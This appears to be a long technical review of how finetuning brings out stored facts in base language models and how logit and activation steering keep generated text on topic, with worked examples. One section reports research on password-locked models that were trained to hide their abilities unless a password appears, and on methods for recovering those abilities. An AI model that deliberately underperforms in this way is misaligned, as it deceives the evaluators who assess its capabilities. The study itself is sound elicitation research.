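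Exam scores also suggest that the first abstracts changed the model's topic more than its knowledge. On six medical subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 7B averaged 47.1% before finetuning, 47.3% after 1,000 abstracts and 48.7% after a million. The first thousand abstracts had already moved the model towards biomedical text, but an exam question sets its own topic, so that shift does little to help the model answer. The later gain may come from new knowledge, though it is small enough that some of it could be chance.

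The separation between style and content isn't perfect. A technical term in an abstract belongs to both, for example, and a text about an invented disease may be improbable partly because it reads oddly.

### Why a shift of topic brings out facts

Finetuning can make a model state many more facts even if it changes little besides the topic. It only has to change $p(d \mid \text{prompt})$, the probability of each type of document given the prompt.

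Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model continues a prompt as an article about a certain lighthouse 5% of the time. It gives the right opening year in 60% of those articles and in 1% of other text, so the right year appears in about 4% of all completions. If a finetune raises the share of lighthouse articles to 90%, the right year appears in 54%, even if the finetuning texts never mention it.

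If the model never stored the year, and gives the right one with a probability of only 1% even within an article, the same shift of topic leaves the overall probability at 1%. The test therefore helps show whether the model had stored the year.

A strong effect on the first ten tokens may be enough, because a model that starts an article about a lighthouse will probably keep writing about it for a while. Zhang and Wu measured the probabilities of existing texts and did not check the accuracy of new ones, so their results make this explanation plausible but do not test it directly.

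### Answers that the finetuning never contained

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) tested this more directly in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They finetuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on questions about the country, sport or occupation of various subjects. In one experiment, the training answer was always "USA" for country, "soccer" for sport and "actor" for occupation. They then tested the models only on questions with other answers.

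The model got 20.1% of the answers right with prompting alone and 44.5% after finetuning on well-known subjects. The training data contained none of these answers, so apart from some lucky guesses, the model must have drawn on facts from pretraining. The training even pushed the model toward answering "actor", which was always wrong in the test.

The comparison with prompting is weaker than it looks because the prompt contained no worked examples, and adding a few might have recovered much of the same knowledge. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that finetuning was needed to retrieve the facts, though it is good evidence that they were in the model.

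Ghosal and colleagues also varied how well known the training facts were, which they measured by the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page. For a separate test on history questions, they sorted the training questions by how well the model already predicted the answers.

| Finetuned on | Questions with unseen answers | History, Llama-2-7B | History, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 20.1% | not reported | not reported |
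| Less-known half | 37.4% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Both halves | not reported | 58.8% | 67.4% |
| Better-known half | 44.5% | 61.4% | 68.7% |

All the training facts were true, yet training on the less-known half gave worse results every time than training on the better-known half. On history, adding the less-known half to the better-known half lowered the score. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as harm, but in the first column, training on even the less-known facts scored far above prompting alone, so there, at least, the harm is relative to training on better-known facts.

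### How finetuning can hide a stored fact

The proposed explanation concerns attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next prediction. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about the name, or rely on the word "occupation" and produce a common one, such as "actor".

A simplified version shows how this loses facts. Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention on the name and $1-\alpha$ the share on the question words. Let $S$ be how strongly the name favours the right answer over "actor", and $g$ how strongly the question words favour "actor". The right answer wins if

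$$\alpha S > (1-\alpha)\,g$$

If $g = 1$, and $S = 4$ for a famous person and $1.5$ for an obscure one, a model that divides its attention equally gets both right. If the name's share falls to 0.3, the famous person's occupation still wins, by 1.2 to 0.7, but the obscure person's loses, by 0.45 to 0.7. The model stores the obscure fact as strongly as before but no longer states it.

Ghosal and colleagues proved for a one-layer network that training on weakly stored facts reduces attention to the name. When the name helps little with a training question, the model can lower its loss by relying on the question words. Those words are the same for every name, so the change also affects questions about everyone else. Training on strongly stored facts has the opposite effect. In Llama, the copies trained on less-known facts paid less attention to names in the test questions. As the inequality predicts,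 the two kinds of training gave similar results for the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but their results diverged for more obscure ones.

Finetuning a model on obscure lighthouses to find out what it knows about them may make it worse at using that knowledge. If it then gets the facts wrong, it may still have known them before the finetuning.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

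Facts that are new to the model seem to cause a similar problem. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed in 2024 that finetuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate about other facts, which they attributed to overfitting, according to Ghosal and colleagues. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in long texts and for individual claims in instruction data.

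*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) divides the facts in a way that separates the possible effects. Some of the training facts are ones the model already knows well, and the rest are unknown to it. A third group consists of well-known facts that the training leaves out. Since the facts have little to do with one another, accuracy on each group measures something different:

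- On the known training facts, it reflects how well the model has learned the question format.
- On the unknown training facts, it reflects how much new knowledge the model has taken in.
- On the known facts left out of training, it reflects whether the model can still use what it had before.

The paper interprets a drop in the last of these as forgetting. In Ghosal's account, the fact survives but has less influence on the answer. The model's answers would look the same either way, but a probe, or a prompt that restores the original passage, might distinguish the two explanations.

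The proportion of new facts matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) trained models on four types of fact and replaced between 5% and 100% of one type with facts the models didn't know. Accuracy on other facts of that type fell gradually at first, then sharply once the unknown facts dominated. Accuracy on other types also fell somewhat. A small group of entirely unknown facts did more damage than a mixture of known and unknown ones. This fits Ghosal's finding that a random half of the training questions worked almost as well as the best-known half. Including some familiar facts in training seems to be enough to keep a model using what it has stored.

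### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody has a complete record of what an ordinary model knows, so it is hard to tell how often finetuning fails to reveal something. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in a model. They trained it to perform as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

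The locked models were 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models for programming, mathematics and criticism of faulty code, and Mistral-7B for multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise than a choice among four letters, which carries at most two bits.

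The ability also came back in subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics did about as well across all areas as models trained on examples from every area. Training on programming could unlock mathematics and vice versa, even when the two had different passwords. But demonstrations from a subject that the team had never locked were not very effective. So when finetuning on another subject is used as a comparison, it may or may not restore the ability, depending on whether the two subjects share whatever is suppressing it.

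Bad demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password. Training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, even though those answers can't have taught the models anything they lacked. As with the poems, almost any training seems to disturb the existing habit a little.

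Unlocking an ability with a single demonstration is probably close to a best case. The team had specifically trained the models to perform well with the password, so the ability was easy to elicit, and they had hidden it with only a short finetune. To test whether the short finetune mattered, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, on an artificial task of combining simple functions. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data. A fact that appeared only twice in a base model's pretraining data, and that nobody has prompted the model to state, may be harder to elicit.

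*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of unlocking such models. Finetuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the answer for the model both did reasonably well, but changing the activations was ineffective.

### How few parameters it takes

Another way to rule out new knowledge is to train too few parameters to store it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap.

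*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, enough for 23 birthdays, and 10,000 hold about 2.5 kilobytes, or a page of text. The estimate describes models trained in full on controlled datasets, so it is only a rough guide for a handful of parameters. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes. The rest of what the model needs for the task must come from the frozen weights.

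This doesn't mean that the model already had the complete skill. Part of the gap may come from not answering in the expected format, which takes very little information to fix. Also, "up to half" means that half was the best result with so few parameters.

Counting parameters gives an upper limit on what training could have added. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure what it did add. During the first pass through $n$ examples, they record the loss $\ell$ on each one just before the model trains on it. They then subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples:

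$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

For example, suppose two models each start with a loss of 5 bits per answer and end with a loss of 1 after 100 examples. The first model's loss drops to 1 after a single example, so its losses add up to 104 bits and its EDL is 4. The second's falls steadily, averaging 3, so its losses add up to 300 bits and its EDL is 200. Both improve by the same amount, but the first needed one example to settle which of its existing abilities to use, while the second had to build up the ability.

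Donoway and colleagues checked the measure by shuffling the labels at random, which left nothing general to learn, and the EDL fell to nearly zero. When they taught models a skill in advance, such as multiplication in a different notation, the later training took 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance on tasks it could already do.

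EDL is most useful for skills like multiplication, where good results on new problems could come from a rule the model has just learned. For arbitrary facts that the finetuning leaves out, counting correct answers is enough. EDL also depends on the training procedure, and a model that is only learning the answer format can seem to be revealing a skill it already had. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

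### Traces of the finetuning subject

Small finetunes can also make a model lean towards their subject where it doesn't belong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers or members of the team had finetuned for a narrow purpose. Nearly all of them started as chat models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

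$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

The activation differences reflected the finetuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the team amplified these differences and added them back while the model was generating text, the model produced text like its finetuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model finetuned on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the models when it had these results and could ask the models up to five questions. Without the activation results, it identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 questions.

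The bias seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by treating all text as if it were about baking. When the team removed the bias from a Qwen model and a Llama model, both models became worse at predicting their finetuning texts and better at predicting ordinary web text. The results for a third model, Gemma 3 1B, were unclear.

A model that writes more about lighthouses after training on lighthouse articles may have learned only to write about them. What it writes may also be false. Twenty of the 33 models were finetuned on documents that present false claims as fact, such as incorrect instructions for baking a cake, and their activations showed the subject just as clearly.

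Finetuning can also produce more true statements just by making the model write about a subject more often, without making it more accurate. Suppose a base model writes about lighthouses in 5 of 100 completions before finetuning and in 90 afterwards. Each of these completions makes ten statements about lighthouses, and 60% are right both before and after. The number of true statements rises from 30 to 540, and the number of false ones from 20 to 360. Some of the 540 may well come from latent knowledge, but the increase is not evidence of it. To show latent knowledge, the model has to get specific facts right that the finetuning texts left out, and do so more often than a good guesser would.

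Minder's results may overstate the problem for very small finetunes. The false-fact models were trained on tens of thousands of documents, and the bias shrank when the team used fewer. The team found little or no bias after broad chat training. Mixing in ordinary web text also helped. One web text for every ten finetuning documents weakened the bias considerably, and two for every one brought the steered text close to normal, though some models then learned the intended facts less well. Zhang and Wu found less benefit when they mixed Wikipedia articles into their biomedical abstracts, and concluded that removing most of the shift in topic could take a great deal of general text. They measured the probability of whole documents, while Minder's team looked at amplified activations, so a model might pass Minder's test and still favour the subject when it writes.

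## Steering by changing token probabilities

Finetuning a base model on lighthouse articles changes its weights and can make it write about lighthouses where they don't belong. Someone who wants a single page about lighthouses can instead change the logits, the scores the model gives every token before the sampling program picks one. Temperature and truncation adjust these scores without reference to the prompt. Several other methods make a second set of predictions, with the same model or a different one, and adjust the scores according to how the two sets differ.

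### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance measures how much difference the prompt makes to each token and exaggerates it. At every step the program runs the model twice, once on the prompt $c$ followed by the text written so far, $w_{<i}$, and once on the text so far without the prompt. It takes the difference between the two log probabilities, multiplies it by a strength $\gamma$, and adds the result to the log probability without the prompt:

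$$\log \hat{p}(w_i) = \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w_i \mid c, w_{<i}) - \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\big]$$

Then it rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At $\gamma = 0$, the prompt has no effect. At $\gamma = 1$, the terms computed without the prompt cancel, which leaves ordinary sampling. Above 1, the prompt affects the probabilities more than it does in ordinary sampling.

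Suppose the prompt is the title of a lighthouse article, the text so far ends with "the keeper climbed up to the", and only three tokens can follow. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Token | With the prompt | Without it | Difference in logs | With guidance, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 | 0.46 |
| roof | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
| attic | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.41 | 0.14 |

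For "lamp", the log probability without the prompt is −2.30. Adding 1.5 times 1.10 gives about −0.65, and exponentiating that gives 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.46 and 0.16 for the other two tokens, and dividing all three by their total gives the last column. "Roof" was the most likely token in both runs, but "lamp" overtakes it because it is the only token the prompt makes more likely. A temperature of 0.67 would instead have raised "roof" from 0.50 to 0.58. At $\gamma = 3$, guidance would give "lamp" a probability of 0.86.

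The name "classifier-free guidance" comes from image generation. Early image generators used a separate classifier to estimate $p(c \mid w)$, the probability of the prompt given the output. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(w \mid c)/p(w)$, so classifier-free guidance can get it from the generator itself, run with and without the prompt. Image models need special training to work without a caption, but language models don't, because they can already continue text from any starting point.

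Guidance should counteract drift once it has begun. If the article has moved on to the keeper's lunch, the run without the prompt predicts more text about lunch. The run with the prompt still has the title in its context, so it gives words about lighthouses a little more probability, and guidance enlarges that difference. When the text so far already makes the subject obvious, the two runs assign nearly the same probabilities and guidance changes little.

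### The first full test

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) did the first broad test on language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They ran three families of base models, GPT-2, Pythia and the original LLaMA, on nine standard benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on four of the benchmarks at $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$.

| Test | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
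|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 51.2 → 62.5 | 70.4 → 80.6 | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 51.1 → 56.5 | 64.1 → 72.6 | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts, no source given) | 14.7 → 15.2 | 33.4 → 32.1 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a blank refers to) | 58.3 → 55.6 | 65.0 → 63.4 | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

The passages in LAMBADA are chosen so that people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. A model scores better if it uses distant context, so guidance should help most on tests like this. With guidance, LLaMA-7B scored higher than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that scored 77.9%. But on WinoGrande, guidance lowered the scores of all fifteen models, and Sanchez and colleagues don't know why.

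Despite the paper's title, these benchmarks didn't measure whether a model stays on topic. The answers are often only one or two tokens long, and the team acknowledges that a model is unlikely to wander in so short an answer. A small experiment with GPT-J, another base model, came closer to measuring this. The team asked for code in a particular programming language, and GPT-J used that language 73% of the time without guidance, 86% at $\gamma = 1.25$ and 77% at $\gamma = 1.75$.

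The evidence for long prose is a handful of printed samples. Given "The dragon flew over Paris, France", GPT-2 Large without guidance wrote that the dragon went on to Brussels, then switched to the rat population of the United States and a bird flu vaccine. With guidance at $\gamma = 1.5$, the dragon landed in a park, where residents discussed whether they preferred the golden dragon or the blue one. The samples clearly show the intended effect, but the team chose them and didn't score a larger set.

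Too much guidance makes a model's answers less accurate. A small base model for Python code solved 11.0% of 164 programming problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at $\gamma = 1.1$ and 8.6% at $\gamma = 2$. When the model had 100 attempts per problem, even mild guidance reduced the share of problems it solved from 22.0% to 20.1%, probably because the attempts became more alike. In two post-trained models that reasoned through arithmetic problems, strong guidance kept the answers in the right format but made more of them wrong.

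Guidance also nearly doubles the computation, so a user could instead run a model twice the size with about the same amount of computation. The two choices did not differ significantly on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two, including LAMBADA, and the larger model did better on TriviaQA and WinoGrande. The comparison used the best guidance strength for each model, which favours guidance somewhat. Guidance has a more certain advantage in memory, because the smaller model fits on cheaper hardware.

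### Negative prompts

The second run doesn't have to leave the prompt out. The program can give it a different prompt, $\bar{c}$, that describes what the user wants to avoid:

$$\log \hat{p}(w_i) = \log p(w_i \mid \bar{c}, w_{<i}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w_i \mid c, w_{<i}) - \log p(w_i \mid \bar{c}, w_{<i})\big]$$

Guidance enlarges only the difference between the two prompts, because whatever they have in common roughly cancels. For example, to make a base model's page about a lighthouse read more like an encyclopedia, one could use an encyclopedia heading as the prompt and a travel blog heading about the same lighthouse as the negative prompt. Using an encyclopedia heading about a different subject as the negative prompt would instead strengthen the page's focus on the lighthouse.

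Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts on GPT4All-J, a post-trained chatbot that often ignored instructions about style. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction to write "an appropriate response", and the prompt was an edited version of that instruction, such as one asking for "a sad response". People compared replies with and without guidance. At $\gamma = 3$, they preferred the guided reply 75% of the time for following the edited instruction and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's question. At $\gamma = 4$ and above, relevance declined.

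This is the paper's most quoted result, but it concerns a chatbot's style rather than whether a base model stays on topic. The 75% is also imprecise, because the study collected 611 votes across six strengths. If the votes were spread evenly, the figure is based on about 100 votes and has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

### Subtracting a weaker model

Better evidence about long text comes from an earlier method that compares two models instead of two prompts. Small language models loop, drift and contradict themselves more than large ones. In contrastive decoding, developed by Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, the program therefore looks for tokens that a large model rates much higher than a small one does:

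$$\text{score}(w) = \log p_{\text{large}}(w \mid x) - \log p_{\text{small}}(w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far. Used alone, this score produces nonsense. In one of the team's examples, the sensible next token was "1961". The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion, but the small model's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. The program therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's. When the team removed this rule, the text became incoherent. Strong classifier-free guidance carries the same risk because it also depends on ratios between probabilities, which are least reliable when both probabilities are tiny.

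The team used base models from 2019 and 2022, each paired with the smallest model in its family. The models received the first 32 words of a news article, Wikipedia article or story and wrote 256 more tokens. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation, a rough measure of staying on topic. Diversity is low when a text repeats itself. These are the results for OPT-13B, a base model from Meta.

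| Method | Wikipedia: coherence | Wikipedia: diversity | Stories: coherence | Stories: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Greedy decoding scores higher than top-p sampling on coherence only because repeating the same sentence keeps its text on topic. Contrastive decoding scores highest on coherence with little loss of diversity.

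Human raters, who were told that a coherent text stays on topic, also favored contrastive decoding. On Wikipedia prompts, they found GPT-2 XL's contrastive text more coherent in 71% of pairs and its top-p text more coherent in 20%. For OPT-13B, the figures were 56% and 24%. Contrastive decoding also improved coherence more than using a larger model did. It raised GPT-2 XL's coherence score from 0.56 with ordinary sampling to 0.69, while GPT-3 scored 0.57 with ordinary sampling. This fits the later finding that entropy on prose rises almost as fast in large base models as in small ones.

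A model can also serve as its own weaker version when given only the last few words. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, gave GPT-2 the phrase 'Ballad metre is "less regular and more conversational" than common', which should end with "metre". GPT-2 ranked "metre" thirteenth, with a probability of 0.6%, when given the full text, and 14,103rd when given only the end. Combining the two predictions as in guidance, with $\gamma = 1.5$, raised "metre" to first place at 16.2%.

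To test longer text, Whitammer and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 completions of up to 200 tokens. They counted the tokens that were easy to predict from the full text but not from the last 20 tokens, since these connect a sentence to something much earlier. Such tokens made up 4.03% of human text, 3.62% of text from top-p sampling and 3.95% with a mild boost equivalent to $\gamma = 1.1$. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 without any boost gave 4.15%, but the text was too predictable overall. Larger models did best on LAMBADA with a smaller boost, so the method may help current models less.

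### Borrowing a small model's finetuning

Instead of subtracting a small model from a large one, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, add the difference between two small ones. They take the logits $s$ of a large base model, a small post-trained model and the small model's own base version, and compute

$$s_{\text{steered}} = s_{\text{large base}} + (s_{\text{small tuned}} - s_{\text{small base}})$$

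The bracketed term is what finetuning changed in the small model. The three models only need to share a vocabulary, and the large model's weights stay fixed. The table shows results for the base version of Llama-2-70B, steered with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions.

| | Base | Steered | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
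| School mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| True answers on TruthfulQA | 60.0% | 92.3% | 85.8% |

Across five measures, steering closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat versions. The result for TruthfulQA, the test built on common misconceptions, looks like a cure for false statements. But the tokens that steering promoted most often began phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". A habit of contradicting the question does well on such a test even if the model has gained no facts. (It wasn't mostly a matter of refusing to answer, since 92.8% of the steered answers were still informative.)

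A separate experiment gives more evidence about stored facts. Liu and colleagues finetuned the 7B model on TriviaQA questions, and it answered 55.8% of new ones correctly. The 70B base model got 45.2% unsteered and 62.7% when steered with the finetuned 7B model, almost matching a 70B model finetuned directly (63.1%). The steered model scored about seven points higher than the finetuned 7B model, and those extra correct answers most likely came from facts in the 70B model's own weights. As with a small finetune, the 7B model mainly supplied the form of an answer.

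### Weighing whole continuations

All of these methods adjust one token at a time and can't account for how a token will affect later ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the prompt "The Fed says" and a rule against words of more than five letters. A program that blocked any token breaking the rule wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The program allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but no permitted token could finish the word.

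The alternative is to apply the rule to complete texts. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for a whole text and $\Phi(x)$ is a score for how well it meets the user's requirement, the program should draw texts from

$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\Phi(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. As with temperature applied to whole texts, nobody can compute $Z$ directly, so sequential Monte Carlo steering approximates the result with a group of drafts:

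1. The program starts several drafts and extends each by a token.
2. It multiplies each draft's weight by a number that reflects how well the extension meets the requirement.
3. It copies drafts with high weights, drops those with low weights and repeats the process.

Suppose a model is equally likely to start a sentence with either of two words, but only 10% of continuations meet the requirement after the first word, compared with 90% after the second. Blocking bad tokens leaves the first word at 50%, because the word itself breaks no rule. Yet only 10% of the complete texts that meet the requirement begin with it. Suppose the program has ten drafts, five with each opening, and the weights reflect this difference at the next step. The next set of ten will then have about one draft with the first word and nine with the second. In the Fed example, a draft ending in "mortg" loses nearly all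 its weight because the permitted next tokens have almost no probability. Lew and colleagues got "it will buy $100B in debt per month", followed by two more sentences that obeyed the rule.

The requirement can also be that a text is likely under several prompts at once, or that another program scores it highly. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) used checks such as running unfinished code on a test case. Small open models steered this way outperformed models more than eight times their size at writing data science code and database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules.

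Keeping prose on topic wasn't one of the four tasks. In principle, a program could score each paragraph on whether it stays on topic and drop the drafts that drift. It would still have to generate several drafts, and it could detect drift only after it had begun, because the ideal weight for a draft depends on the average score of all its possible continuations, which is as hard to compute as the future entropy needed for calibration.

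### Logit interventions in 2026

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler adjustment that needs no second model and no second run. The method starts with texts labelled, for example, "elementary" or "advanced", and calculates how typical each token is of each label. At every step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 most typical of the desired label. This makes each of those 50 about 4.5 times as likely relative to the other tokens.

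With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model used as a judge assigned the intended reading level to 84.5% of the steered texts, compared with 37.1% when the team only described the level in the prompt. Guessing among the three levels would give 33%. Human readers identified the intended level in 63% to 78% of the steered texts, depending on the level. The strength mattered here too. Adding 1.0 instead of 1.5 gave 64.7%, and adding more than 1.5 also lowered accuracy. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points, so the gain depended on which tokens received higher scores.

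An and colleagues also steered politeness and toxicity, but all three concern how a text is written. A topic may be harder to steer with one fixed list. Lighthouse articles typically use words like "lamp" and "keeper", but favouring them in every sentence could produce a text that repeats those words and says little about any lighthouse.

Classifier-free guidance remains uncommon in everyday text generation. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as not widely adopted for running large language models, and uses the contrast during reinforcement learning instead. *OGLS-SD* (2026) similarly trains reasoning models on the difference between logits conditioned on correct and incorrect solutions. Guidance is more common in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. According to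 *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026), one branch of these models uses the logit version. Guidance may have declined elsewhere partly because people can ask a post-trained model for the style they want, though that doesn't help someone using a base model.

### On topic and still false

Guidance favours text that suggests the prompt, and a false statement can suggest it as strongly as a true one. Suppose a base model has never learned when a certain lighthouse opened. With the article's title in its context, the model spreads its probability over many nineteenth-century years, because most lighthouse articles mention such years. Guidance makes those years more likely and 2015 less likely. This makes a plausible date more likely, but it doesn't help distinguish the correct year from the other nineteenth-century ones.

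The same pattern appears in a sample that Li and colleagues use to illustrate the coherence of contrastive decoding. The prompt introduces a Sonic the Hedgehog game from 1991. Top-p sampling drifted into an email and then a complaint about music charts. The contrastive text stayed on Sonic games, but it described the 1991 game as a spiritual successor to *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which came out in 1994. Guidance didn't prevent contradictions either. In one of the guided dragon samples, the dragon has seven heads at birth and twenty-seven in 1425.

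Guidance can make a model use facts in its prompt. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduces context-aware decoding, which runs the model on a question with and without a source document, then applies the guidance formula with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA answered that Argentina had won two World Cups, even though the document in its prompt listed three. Increasing the document's influence should correct such errors. When LLaMA-30B summarized news articles, context-aware decoding raised one measure of factual accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8.

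The method works just as well with a false document. In one test, each document had a random name in place of the correct answer, and a model passed if it gave that name. The table shows how often the base LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer.

| Document | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the correct answer | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| Altered, with a false answer | 9.6% | 37.7% |

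Shi and colleagues count both rows as improvements because they wanted the model to follow its source. That is reasonable when the source is more reliable than the model's memory. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) separates this kind of method from those for questions without a source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) points out another limitation, which is that the strength usually stays fixed even though the text needs the document more at some points than at others.

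Subtracting a prediction can sometimes help a model recall a fact. After "Dante was born in", the words "was born in" favour common birthplaces whoever the subject is. Whitammer and colleagues subtracted the prediction the model makes from those last words alone. This gave the name more influence, and GPT models recalled clearly more facts. The method counters the reliance on a question's wording that finetuning on obscure facts seems to encourage. But guidance doesn't help reliably. On TriviaQA, which also tests recall, it lowered the scores of all four LLaMA models and the three largest Pythia models.

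## Steering by changing internal activations

Guidance and the other logit methods act after the model has scored every token. Activation steering instead adds a vector to the model's activations partway through the network, and the remaining layers turn the altered activations into token probabilities. The weights stay fixed, and the user can change the vector's strength or remove the vector at any time. The method requires access to the activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't provide.

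### Making and adding a steering vector

At each token position, a language model keeps a long vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. To make a steering vector, a program runs the model on two prompts that differ in the wanted property, records the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at one layer, and subtracts one from the other. It then adds a multiple of the difference at the same layer while the model processes another text:

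$$v = h_+ - h_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the activations move, and a negative value moves them the other way.

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers. A prompt about lighthouses gives the activations (4, 2) and a blank prompt gives (2, 3), so their difference $v$ is (2, −1). A model writing an article about a lighthouse has drifted to the keeper's lunch, and its activations are now (1, 3). For simplicity, we treat the first number as the logit for "lamp" and the second as the logit for "soup", and ignore all other tokens.

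| Strength α | Steered activations | Probability of "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 12% |
| 0.5 | (2, 2.5) | 38% |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 73% |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 98% |

In a real model, many layers come between the addition and the logits, so people have to find a good layer and strength by trial and error. The method also assumes that a property such as "about lighthouses" corresponds to roughly the same direction in many texts.

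Classifier-free guidance also uses the difference between two runs, but it computes a new difference at every token. A steering vector needs only two short runs in advance and adds almost no computation during generation, but it does not adjust to what the model has written since.

### Steering GPT-2 XL towards weddings

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2 XL, a base model whose residual stream has 1,600 numbers. They called the method activation addition. In their main example, they subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings" and added the difference at the start of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The model then continued the prompt for 40 tokens.

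Without steering, about 2% of the completions contained a word such as "bride" or "married". Adding the vector around layer 6, where the effect was strongest, raised this to more than 90%. The effect weakened when the team added the vector at later layers.

This is direct evidence that a vector can set the topic of a base model's text, but a text counted as a success if it contained a single wedding word. In one printed sample, made with a similar vector, the speaker says "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season" and then never mentions a wedding again. Forty tokens is also too short to show whether a text would stay on topic for a page.

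Steering had smaller effects on other topics. The team prompted the model with "Did you know that", steered it with one-word vectors, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each of 100 completions was about the target topic. Relevance rose by 5–20% for every topic except art.

They also compared the wedding vector with a simple prompt, the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. The table shows how each changed GPT-2 XL's perplexity on sentences from web pages.

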